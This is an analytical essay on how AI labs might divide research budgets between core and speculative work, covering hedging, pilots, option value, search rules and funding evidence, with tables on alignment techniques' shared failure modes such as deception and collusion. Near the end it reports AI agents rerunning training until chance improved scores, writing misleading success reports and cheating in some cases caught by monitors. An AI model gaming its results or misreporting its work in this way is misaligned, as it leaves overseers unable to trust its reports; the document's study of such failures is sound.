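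*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) shows that even where values really do differ, a funder who gives each area a fixed amount every year will often miss trades that help both. Suppose that moving $1 million from area B to area A this year would give A 6 more results and B 2 fewer. Next year, B has the better opportunities, and moving $1 million back would give B 6 more and A 2 fewer. Making both moves would give each area 4 more results over the two years, and the funder can see that this is better without knowing how much a result in A is worth compared with one in B.

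The post recommends estimating the relative value of work in different areas, though it says such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative long-term work. A simpler solution is to let programmes lend each other money or chips. Open Philanthropy had already moved partly in this direction in 2017. The post quotes a passage saying that the funder should give up a modest, ordinary amount of good, as judged by one worldview, for an unusually large amount as judged by another.

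### What carries over from financial portfolios

Investors diversify to reduce risk. Splitting money equally between two uncorrelated, equally risky shares lowers the standard deviation of the return by 29 percent without changing the expected return. A donor who cares only about expected results gains nothing from that reduction. Karnofsky wrote that doing no good, unlike going bankrupt, has "no special outsized consequences".

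A lab, however, can go bankrupt. If a lab staked its whole budget every year on a bet with a 50 percent chance of tripling it and a 50 percent chance of losing it all, its expected budget after five years would be 7.6 times its starting budget, but there would be a 97 percent chance that it had gone bankrupt. A lab therefore has good reason to be cautious about bets this large, where a foundation might not.

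Other parts of portfolio theory don't apply well to research. Doubling an investment in shares normally doubles the profit, but doubling a research programme's budget usually produces less than twice the results. Research funders also lack the years of price data that investors use to estimate how shares move together, because nobody can rerun the invention of a training method to see how often it fails when another method does.

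Correlation still matters in research because it changes the expected result when one solution is enough, whereas for an investor it changes only the risk. Even a research head who is completely indifferent to risk should therefore care about it. Suppose two projects each have a 10 percent chance of solving the same problem. The expected number of successes is 0.2 whether or not they are correlated, but a second solution is worth little if only one is needed. The chance of getting at least one is 19 percent if the projects are independent and only 10 percent if they always succeed or fail together.

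### When a second programme is a good hedge

Suppose the core programme has a 60 percent chance of success, and spending some extra money on it would raise that to 65 percent. The same money could instead pay for a second approach that could solve the problem alone. If q is the second approach's chance of success in the cases where the core programme fails, then

chance that at least one succeeds = 0.60 + 0.40 × q

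This exceeds 65 percent when q is above 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5 percent. The second approach's overall chance of success can't settle the matter. In every row of this table, the overall chance is 20 percent:

| How the two are related | Second approach succeeds if the core works | Second approach succeeds if the core fails | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works only where the core fails | 0% | 50% | 80% |
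| Independent | 20% | 20% | 68% |
| Slightly dependent | 25% | 12.5% | 65% |
| Fully dependent | 33.3% | 0% | 60% |

In the fully dependent case, the second approach works only when the core programme also works, so funding it adds nothing. Even a little dependence is enough to cancel the hedge's advantage. In the third row, the correlation coefficient between the two outcomes is only 0.15, and the money would do just as much good in the core programme. A research head who calls two approaches "mostly independent" therefore hasn't yet shown that the second is worth funding.

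The best way to estimate q is probably to list the ways in which the core programme could fail. Let the core programme be monitoring a model's written reasoning, and divide its 40 percent chance of failure into three causes (the numbers are invented):

| Why monitoring fails | Chance | Chance that reading internal activity would then work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models stop writing down their intentions | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
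| New models no longer reason in words | 10% | 20% | 2 points |
| Developers won't pay for safety checks | 10% | 0% | 0 points |

The contributions add up to 7 points, so q is 7 / 40, or 17.5 percent, and the hedge is the better use of the money. The last row is easy to forget because researchers tend to think of technical failures, but a second kind of safety check won't help if developers won't pay for any.

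Funding one hedge doesn't necessarily make the next one less attractive than the core programme. If the approaches are independent, extra core spending that lowers the core programme's chance of failure from 0.40 to 0.35 multiplies the chance of total failure by 0.875, while each hedge with a 20 percent chance of success multiplies it by 0.8. These factors stay the same however many hedges the lab already has. The quality of the candidates usually falls, though, because the first few hedges tend to use up the ideas that don't share an assumption with anything else.

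### When every part has to work

This calculation applies only when one success is enough. Often a plan has several parts that all have to work. A lab might need to both detect that a model is misbehaving and shut it down. If detection has a 60 percent chance of working and shutdown an independent 20 percent chance, the plan has a 12 percent chance. Raising detection to 65 percent would bring the plan's chance to 13 percent, while raising shutdown to 25 percent would bring it to 15 percent. If the two improvements cost the same, the money should go to shutdown, the weaker part.

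Correlation is now an advantage. If shutdown worked only when detection also worked, the plan would succeed 20 percent of the time instead of 12, because no working shutdown method would be wasted by a failure of detection. Research heads who chose approaches just because they were unrelated would lower this plan's chance of success.

Safety work usually combines the two structures. A developer has to deal with every serious threat, but may have several methods for each, any of which would be enough. Suppose there are two independent threats, each with one method that has a 60 percent chance of working. The chance of dealing with both is 36 percent. Adding an independent backup with a 20 percent chance of working raises this to about 41 percent if the backup covers one threat and 49 percent if it covers both. A threat with no method should come first, since the chance of dealing with every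 threat is zero until somebody finds a method for that one.

### Which safety approaches fail together?

People in AI safety have long recommended choosing research by its assumptions. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. One important assumption was how closely future AI would resemble existing systems. Researchers tended to run experiments if they expected a close resemblance and to work on theory if they didn't. Krakovna defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial research because it relied on a combination of assumptions that nobody else was exploring.

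Covering different assumptions is a useful start, but it gives a likely assumption the same weight as a barely plausible one. Under the test above, a project that relies on an assumption no other project shares, with a 2 percent chance of being true, can add at most 2 percentage points, even if the project is certain to succeed when the assumption holds. At least one of the neglected assumptions on Krakovna's list, AI systems built from many separate parts, has held up fairly well, since companies now routinely run groups of agents that divide up a task.

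*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques in more detail. Developers often plan to use several at once, so that another may still work if one fails. Ten layers of protection that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10 percent of the time, and a single layer with a 1 percent failure rate would be much safer.

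Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses another model as the judge. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results.

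Dung and Mai asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. The table gives their ratings:

| Technique | Too costly to adopt | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Models deceive early in training | AI systems collude | Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Judging work is as hard as doing it | Good behaviour doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
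| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows in the table, and human feedback differs only in not involving a second AI that could collude. A lab that funds all three therefore gets very little protection if one of them fails. Adding representation engineering would help more, because it could still work under three of the five conditions that threaten all the others.

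Dung and Mai are particularly interested in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a deceptive model, and representation engineering might work under most of the conditions in which debate fails. Both could still fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. Six of the seven techniques share that weakness, which is a strong argument for research on how training generalises.

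The ratings are a rough guide. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they based it on argument, not experiments. Their text also differs from their table in places. For example, they write that iterated amplification could suffer from deception and collusion, but the table rates it "no" on both. A "yes" means only a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques with the same ratings could still have quite different values of q. A "no" doesn't mean that the technique would be enough on its own.

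The analysis also leaves out monitoring, safety testing and other measures that limit the harm from a badly aligned model. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions, and some may be better hedges than anything in the table. Strict limits on what an AI agent can access, for example, don't depend on whether training aligned it.

Of the seven techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the most distinctive weaknesses, and they are the only two that Dung and Mai rate as too costly to adopt. Dung and Mai expect private labs to avoid both for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects could be better placed to pursue them. They think Scientist AI is the more tractable of the two because it doesn't need people to break down every task.

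## What is a speculative project worth if it can be stopped early?

A lab rarely has to fund a whole speculative project at once. It can fund a small part, look at the results and then decide whether to fund the rest. The ability to stop or expand a project after seeing early results has a value of its own, called option value, which can make a project worth starting even when committing to all of it upfront would lose money.

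Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 5 percent chance of being worth 150. Its expected value is 7.5, so paying for all of it loses 2.5 on average. Now suppose the funder splits it into a pilot that costs 1 and a remainder that costs 9. The pilot passes 80 percent of good projects and 10 percent of bad ones.

Out of 1,000 such projects, 50 are good and 950 are bad. The pilots cost 1,000 in total and pass 40 good projects and 95 bad ones. Finishing those 135 costs another 1,215, and the 40 good ones bring in 6,000. The net gain is 3,785, or about 3.8 per project. The lab misses ten good projects, but it spends 2,215 instead of the 10,000 needed to finish all 1,000.

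In general, if p is the chance that a project is good, d the share of good projects that the pilot passes and f the share of bad ones:

expected gain = p × d × (payoff − remainder) − (1 − p) × f × remainder − pilot

With the numbers above, this is 7.05d − 8.55f − 1. A pilot can miss most of the good projects and still be worth running. If f stays at 10 percent, the lab breaks even when the pilot misses nearly three-quarters of them.

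The gain depends on the lab stopping the 865 projects that fail the pilot. If the lab finishes them anyway, it pays 10 for every project and is back to losing 2.5. Finishing 60 percent of them wipes out the gain. A lab that doubts it will enforce its stopping rules should therefore value the project at −2.5 and turn it down.

### Several attempts at once

A lab with several approaches to one problem can pilot them all at once and continue with the best. The economist Richard Nelson made a well-known case for this in 1961. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through his example, in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40 percent chance of being good, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it costs another $100 million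 and takes another 50 months. The air force has to finish one design, even if all of them are poor.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |

The second prototype costs $10 million, but it lowers the chance of having only poor designs from 60 to 36 percent, which saves $12 million on average. Two prototypes are therefore cheaper and faster than one. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three are best.

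*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), an earlier RAND Corporation memorandum, lists the conditions that most clearly favour this strategy: the advance is large, it is quite unclear which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. A lab that tries several new training methods on small models before scaling up one of them often meets these conditions.

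Scherer objects that Nelson left out an obvious alternative: building one prototype at a time and dropping it if the design is poor. Trying up to three designs in turn costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. Building three prototypes at once is still better if a month's delay costs $1 million, but building them one at a time is better if it costs $300,000. A lab in a close race should therefore run more attempts in parallel than a university group with the same ideas.

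The two strategies also combine well. Suppose each project has a 5 percent chance of success, and a funder wants a 95 percent chance of at least one success within six rounds. Scherer calculated that the cheapest schedule is to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects. Starting small saves money because an early success makes the larger rounds unnecessary. The exact schedule made little difference to the cost, though, and in a related calculation the total number of projects mattered much more than their timing.

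Running projects one after another helps if finishing one makes the next more likely to succeed. There is more reason to run them at the same time if teams can exchange ideas as they work, or if a second success would still be useful.

The atomic bomb programme is probably the most famous case of parallel research. In 1942 the United States was supporting five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. Their ranking by perceived promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but the government cancelled its production plant less than a year later. If the government had backed only one favourite, it could easily have chosen the centrifuge. But delay would have been extremely damaging in this wartime project, so it is weak evidence of how many approaches an ordinary research programme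 should fund.

### Which project to try first

If a lab does take turns, it has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best one for a searcher who can try any number of projects but will use only the best result. Each project gets a reservation price, z. This is the guaranteed payoff that would make the searcher indifferent between accepting it and trying the project:

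c = β × E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β) × z

Here c is the project's cost, x is its uncertain payoff, E means expected value, and β is what a payoff of 1 at the end of the project is worth today. If delay doesn't matter, β is 1 and the last term disappears. The cost then equals the expected amount by which the payoff exceeds z.

Weitzman's rule is to try the project with the highest reservation price next, and to stop once the best result so far is higher than every remaining reservation price. If a project pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, and delay doesn't matter, the formula becomes

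z = R − c/p

Weitzman's example has two technologies, alpha and omega, for making the same product, and an interest rate of 10 percent per period. The reservation prices in the table come from applying the formula to his numbers.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 15 | 20 |
| Duration | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Payoff | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Value if the firm can try only this one | 55.5 | 19.7 |
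| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |
| Value of the best plan that starts with it | 55.9 | 56.3 |

The firm should try omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and safer, and is worth nearly three times as much on its own. If omega pays 240, the firm doesn't need to develop alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available. Only payoffs above z affect a project's reservation price, so a high chance of total failure doesn't count against trying it early. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, has a similar example in which starting with the safer option would save nothing, because the searcher would go on to try the other one whatever happened.

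Starting with omega gains only 0.4 in Weitzman's example, because a long shot usually fails and so trying it first rarely saves the cost of the alternative. The gain is larger when the alternative is expensive. Suppose a reliable method costs 80 and produces a result worth 100, while a test costing 3 has a 10 percent chance of finding another way to the same result. The reliable method alone has a net value of 20, and starting with the test raises the expected net value to 25.

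The rule holds only if the searcher knows every cost and probability, the payoffs are independent, projects run one at a time, and there is no deadline. The searcher must also pay for each project in full, so the rule does not cover the pilots described earlier. Weitzman called many of these assumptions unrealistic and offered the rule as a rough planning guide.

Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices still give the best order for many kinds of searcher who learn about the alternatives as they go. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, considered a searcher who can take an option without testing it, as a lab does when it puts a new data recipe straight into a large training run. This possibility can change both the best order and when to stop.

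Revenue during the search can also change the order in which projects should be tried. Weitzman noted that a cheap, low-risk project might come first if it brings in modest benefits while the search for something better continues. AI companies sell their current models while they look for the next method, so they have some reason to finish a small, reliable improvement before trying a speculative project.

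### Repeated choices and the Gittins index

In Weitzman's model, the searcher learns everything about a project in one go. Most research gives a little information for each month of work, and a lab can drop a project and come back to it. The Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins developed in the 1970s, extends Weitzman's idea to such repeated choices. It gives each project a score:

index = highest possible value of (expected discounted payoff until stopping ÷ expected discounted time until stopping)

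A project's index is its highest value across all the rules the lab could use for deciding when to stop. Each month, the lab works on the project with the highest index. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index, Pandora’s Box, and Miller’s Model of Learning*, treats a simple job search as the most basic case. The searcher faces one kind of trial and has nothing to learn about the odds, so the only decision is when to stop.

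Suppose a new research method has a 5 percent chance of producing 1 unit of value every month, and otherwise produces nothing. A one-month trial shows whether it works, and the lab stops at once if it doesn't. If a payoff counts for 10 percent less with each month of delay, a success is worth 10 units in total, so the expected payoff is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5. With months discounted the same way, the expected time is 1 for the trial plus 0.05 × 9 for the months after a success, or 1.45. The index is the expected payoff divided by the expected time, 0.5 / 1.45, or about 0.34.

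The lab should therefore try the new method if its established method produces less than 0.34 a month. Someone who compared only next month's expected output would value the new method at 0.05 and almost always reject it.

The index gives the best order if the projects are independent, the lab works on one at a time, future payoffs lose value at a constant rate, and a project doesn't change while it waits. The last condition is especially doubtful in AI. A method that a lab sets aside for six months may work better on a newer model, or a competitor may publish it first.

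### A short time horizon

The new method scores well because a success would pay off for a long time. If the work has to end on a fixed date, there is less time to use what the trial reveals. The table shows how productive the established method can be before the trial stops being worthwhile, this time with no discounting:

| Months left, including the trial | Highest monthly output of the established method that justifies a trial |
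|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 0.76 |

Trying the new method has no option value with one month left, but with five years left it is worth trying even if the established method is three-quarters as productive as the new one would be at its best.

This matters for AI safety because people disagree widely about how much time is left. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A funder who thinks today's kind of safety research will matter much less once such a system exists should be more reluctant to explore than one who expects decades of gradual progress. The funder doesn't need to know the exact date, because a 10 percent chance each month that the work will stop mattering has the same effect as the 10 percent discount in the example above.

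Weitzman's example changes in the same way. If the firm has time for only one technology, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5, over omega, which is worth 19.7. A short horizon is a weaker argument against hedges that developers could use immediately, such as limits on what AI agents can access.

### When there is no cheap pilot

Some projects can't be tested at a tenth of their cost. If the project in the first example still costs 10 in total but its pilot costs 3, the expected gain falls from 3.8 to 2.1. It falls to zero when the pilot costs about 5.4. A training method that shows its advantage only in a very large run may need a pilot that costs well over that.

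A small test can also give the wrong answer. If the pilot still cost 1 but passed only 20 percent of the good projects, the lab would lose 0.4 on average. A pilot that passes good and bad projects at the same rate is worthless. This can be a problem in theoretical research, where a year's work on the mathematics of agents may look much the same whether or not it will eventually succeed.

Safety projects can also be hard to judge early. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, point out that some failures may appear only when an AI agent works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest looking for quick measurements that predict the results of long experiments, and training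 models to forecast which experiments will work. Either would serve as a low-cost pilot, which this research now lacks.

### How AI agents change the cost of a trial

Where a quick test exists, AI agents have made it far easier to try ideas. Chen and colleagues had agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip and got a score from a separate evaluation system. The agents tried about 150 methods for a typical failure.

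An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour. The $4 doesn't include the cost of the chips used for training. In an earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, agents and model training together cost $22 an hour over 800 hours of research, about a seventh of a human researcher's pay.

Chen and colleagues also collected human ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas before submitting them. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150 noisy results, so it probably overstates how well the method works (the optimizer's curse).

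The agents ran many trials but did not try many approaches. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic technique, which came from the best-known paper on the subject. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judged sufficiently novel, the scores were as good or better. In a separate test of the models' behaviour, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A lab that wants hedges from its agents will probably have to ask for unusual approaches, because otherwise it may get 150 projects that all fail for the same reason.

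Agents are also affecting ordinary research at OpenAI. The company reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, though its supply of compute had also grown, so agents may not be the only cause. Its researchers increasingly use agents to monitor experiments, among other tasks, which could help them notice a failing run sooner. People still decide which ideas and results to pursue.

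Cheaper pilots make more long shots worth trying, but only up to a point. In the first example, the pilot is worth running if a project has at least a 1.7 percent chance of being good. If agents cut the cost of the pilot from 1 to 0.1, the minimum falls to 0.9 percent. Even free pilots would lower it only to 0.8 percent, because the lab would still waste money on bad projects that passed. The accuracy of the pilot then matters much more than its price:

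| Pilot | Cost | Bad projects that pass | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by people | 1 | 10% | 3.8 |
| Run by agents, equally accurate | 0.1 | 10% | 4.7 |
| Run by agents that exaggerate their results | 0.1 | 50% | 1.3 |

The percentages are invented, but exaggeration is a real problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain once Epoch AI allowed for slower training, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

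Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote misleading reports of their success. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents used the same trick. In that study, though, a separate system scored the agents' work and monitors read it, and they found cheating in only 2.4 percent of cases. The two studies gave agents very different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that outside scoring reduced cheating, but letting an agent grade its own pilot would still be unwise.

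Agents can also give up too soon. Fable 5.1, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, tried to reproduce it but stopped after several negative experiments. A lab that relied on this pilot would have dropped a method that works.

Epoch AI tested the models against only one human method, and newer models scored better, so these weaknesses may not last. For now, a lab should be willing to pay people to check promising results. Suppose a careful check of each project that passed the exaggerated pilot cut the share of bad projects passing back to 10 percent without rejecting any good ones. If each check cost 1, ten times as much as the pilot, the expected gain would rise from 1.3 to 4.2.

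However, checking may be hard to do well. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read through the logs often misunderstood what had happened.

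## What share should go to speculative work?

Many companies and funders choose a round percentage for speculative work instead of estimating returns. The best-known example is Google's 70/20/10 split, which co-founder Sergey Brin explained in the company's *2004 Founders' Letter*.

### Google's 70/20/10 rule

Google put 70 percent of its effort into search and advertising, 20 percent into adjacent products such as Gmail, and 10 percent into anything else. Brin justified this split by saying that extra resources have diminishing returns in almost any undertaking. That is a good argument against giving the core product everything, but it would support an 85/10/5 split just as well.

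Hicks (2005) reports in *Google Reveals Its Product Formula* that Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, told analysts the formula came from Brin's mathematical calculations. When Google compared its operations with the formula, it found that they already nearly matched. The numbers may therefore have partly described what Google was doing anyway.

For 70/20/10 to be the best split, Google would have to believe that, at equal budgets, an extra dollar adds more in the core than in the experimental projects. It would have to add seven times as much if returns are logarithmic, or 2.6 times as much if returns grow with the square root of spending.

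The rule also had no fixed unit. Brin wrote about effort, while Schmidt spoke to the analysts about product investments and applied the rule to managers' time in *My golden rule* (Battelle, 2005). For a while, managers put the three kinds of project in different rooms so that they would notice if they had spent too long in one. Separately, Google's "20 percent time" let engineers spend about a day a week on their own projects. Schmidt credited this allowance with virtually everything new at Google, whereas the other co-founder, Larry Page, later credited the 10 percent.

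The 10 percent paid for at least one enormous success. Google's *2007 Founders' Letter* gives Android, the phone operating system, as an example of that work. But one success can't show whether 10 percent was a better share than 5 or 20.

In *Managing Your Innovation Portfolio* (2012), the consultants Nagji and Tuff studied industrial, technology and consumer goods firms. Those that put about 70 percent of their innovation activity into core products, 20 percent into adjacent ones and 10 percent into "transformational" ones did better than their peers, with price-to-earnings ratios typically 10 to 20 percent higher.

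This evidence only weakly supports the rule. A high price-to-earnings ratio mostly reflects what investors expect, and analysts told Nagji and Tuff that they found this split attractive. Firms that are already doing well may also have more money for experiments.

Nagji and Tuff also found that, among high performers that invested at all three levels, transformational projects produced 70 percent of the long-term return on innovation and core projects 10 percent. If those firms also split their spending 70/20/10, a dollar of transformational spending returned 49 times as much as a dollar of core spending. That is probably an average among successful firms, not the return they could expect on the next dollar. If the next dollar did anywhere near as well, the firms should have moved a lot of money out of the core. Nagji and Tuff cite a study in which mature companies entering new businesses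 failed as often as 99 percent of the time.

Nagji and Tuff say that 70/20/10 is no magic formula. They thought 45/40/15 made sense for one mid-stage technology firm and 80/18/2 for a leading consumer goods company. An AI lab would have trouble using any of these splits, because they classify projects by how new the product and its customers are. A new way to train a chatbot could count as core, even if it were the riskiest project in the lab.

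### What public funders reserve

The percentages in American public science are lower. The US National Academies recommended in *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* (2007) that federal research agencies put at least 8 percent of their budgets into high-risk, high-payoff research chosen by programme managers. The NIH's dedicated high-risk programme gets well under 1 percent of the agency's budget.

Reserved shares like these don't measure how much risky research goes on, because scientists also do it with ordinary grants. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) describes how Mario Capecchi asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised Capecchi to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all the effort into the third project anyway, using what the NIH counted as an ordinary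 grant, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

A panel that wants solid preliminary results before awarding a "high-risk" grant will mostly fund projects that are no longer very risky.

### Hassabis's equal split

Google DeepMind describes a much more generous split. In *The future of intelligence*, an episode of its podcast recorded soon after the lab released its Gemini 3 model, chief executive Demis Hassabis said that effectively half of the lab's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, to require both.

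"Effort" could mean people, chips or money, and the split might be very different for each. Half of a lab's researchers could work on new ideas while using a small fraction of its compute. The two halves also overlap. In an interview published by CMSWire, Hassabis said that scaling up "also involves innovation", but distinguished it from "blue sky" ideas such as new architectures. Innovation probably includes a good deal of fairly safe work, so the speculative share could be well below half.

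Labs also differ on what counts as core work and what counts as innovation. Hassabis includes continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training ends, among the unsolved problems that may need a new idea. In an interview that Chiang transcribes in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, Pachocki calls it "the thing that we're building" and says that OpenAI's greatest progress on it so far has come from scaling its existing methods. The same project might count as innovation at Google DeepMind and as core work at OpenAI.

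### Why a 50 percent chance doesn't imply a 50 percent share

In Y Combinator's *How to Build the Future* (2026), Hassabis put the chance that AGI still needs one or two big new ideas at about 50-50. When he spoke to Big Technology, he sounded more inclined to think they would be needed. He didn't derive the equal split from the 50-50 estimate, and it wouldn't follow from it.

Hassabis also told Y Combinator that today's methods will almost certainly be part of the final system. So suppose that scaling has a weight of 1 whether or not an idea is missing. Searching for new ideas has a weight of k if one is missing and is worth nothing otherwise. With a 50 percent chance that one is missing, the expected weight of the search is k/2. Making the marginal returns equal, as before, gives these shares:

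| Weight of the search if an idea is missing (k) | Expected weight | Search's share with logarithmic returns | Search's share with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 67% | 80% |

A 50 percent chance that an idea is missing can justify giving speculative work 6 percent of the budget or 80 percent. An equal split is best only if, when an idea is missing, searching for it is worth twice as much as scaling.

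The value of k depends largely on whether more spending would help find the missing idea. If a lab has dozens of candidate methods and each needs a few thousand chips to test, extra compute could help a great deal. But a lab may believe that something is missing when nobody has a promising candidate. In that case, it may get more from giving a few good people time to think, which costs far less than half its budget.

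The share still depends on the probability. If k was 2 and Hassabis came to think the chance was 25 percent, the search's share would fall from 50 percent to 33 percent with logarithmic returns and to 20 percent with square-root returns.

### Evidence from biomedical research

Azoulay and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that patient funding leads to more exploration. They compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists who relied mainly on NIH grants. HHMI typically appoints people for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction freely. The standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure.

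Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields. They dropped anyone without a close equivalent in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then compared how the two groups' output changed, giving more weight to the prize winners who had most resembled the HHMI scientists before appointment.

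By this estimate, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's papers by 39 percent. It increased papers among the most-cited 5 percent by 55 percent and nearly doubled those in the top 1 percent. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after allowing for the papers' ages. These extra failures are hard to explain if HHMI simply picked people who were about to succeed.

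Azoulay and colleagues say they can't rule out that HHMI was good at picking people who were about to take risks. HHMI scientists also had larger budgets, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The blogger behind Nintil suspects the effect is too good to be true and questions whether the model would work outside a narrow elite.

Azoulay and colleagues compared funding terms, not budget shares, so a lab can't derive a percentage from their study. Their results do suggest that a speculative programme with monthly reviews and fixed deliverables may produce cautious research, however large its share of the budget. A lab that raises the share from 10 to 20 percent but keeps those terms could gain little from the extra money.

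Timing is the main difficulty in applying the result to AI. The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after appointment. An AI programme that started now and took that long to show results would do so well after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. But AI experiments are often much quicker than experiments on mice, so a patiently funded AI programme might need only a year or two, although nobody seems to have measured this.

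Rzhetsky and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, studied the research choices of a whole field. They used millions of biomedical papers and patents spanning 30 years to build a network of molecules, linking pairs with a published relationship. Connecting molecules that are already close together in the network is fairly safe, while connecting distant ones is riskier.

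Rzhetsky and colleagues used the order in which links appeared to infer how scientists typically chose experiments, then simulated thousands of other strategies on a sample of the network. Scientists mostly added knowledge around molecules that were already important, and they became more conservative over time. This strategy was efficient while the network was young but inefficient once it had matured. Taking more risks and publishing failed experiments would have sped up discovery substantially.

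If AI research works in the same way, the speculative share should rise as the core programme matures. But the simulated scientists were searching for links that real scientists had already found, whereas a lab looking for a successor to its current training method can't be sure one exists. Counting links is also a poor way to measure how valuable each discovery is.

The advice about failures carries over more easily. A lab that keeps its results secret can still record failed experiments for its own staff. This takes little effort and stops a second team from repeating them.

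### The case for a protected share

Even a lab that has chosen a sensible share may not stick to it. Whenever a release is close, moving some chips from a speculative project to the next model looks reasonable, because managers can see the benefit to the model but not the loss to the project. Suppose a lab reserves 10 percent of its compute for speculative work, and each month its managers take a tenth of what remains. After a year, the reserve is less than 3 percent of the lab's compute, although no single decision looked drastic. If a rule protects the share, managers have to break it openly to make these cuts.

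A protected share also changes what researchers are willing to try. Azoulay and colleagues draw on their co-author Manso's theory that people explore more if the funder can promise not to drop them after poor early results, even when dropping them would by then be the better choice. Researchers who expect to lose their chips at the next monthly ranking will sensibly pick something that works within a month.

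This seems to conflict with option value, which depends on stopping projects that fail their pilots. HHMI dealt with the problem by scheduling a lenient first review and a second that depended much more on results. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28.3 percent of the remainder at the second, so about 39 percent of the scientists had lost their appointments after two terms. A lab could similarly promise a team six months of compute and then enforce a strict stopping rule. It could also protect the speculative budget as a whole while moving money freely between the projects in it.

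In the interview that Chiang transcribed, Pachocki said OpenAI explicitly reserves a large part of its compute for the most scalable methods, which it believes contribute most to general intelligence, even when the same chips could speed up many smaller projects. Otherwise, he said, it would be easy to divide the compute among all the interesting things and never do the most important ones.

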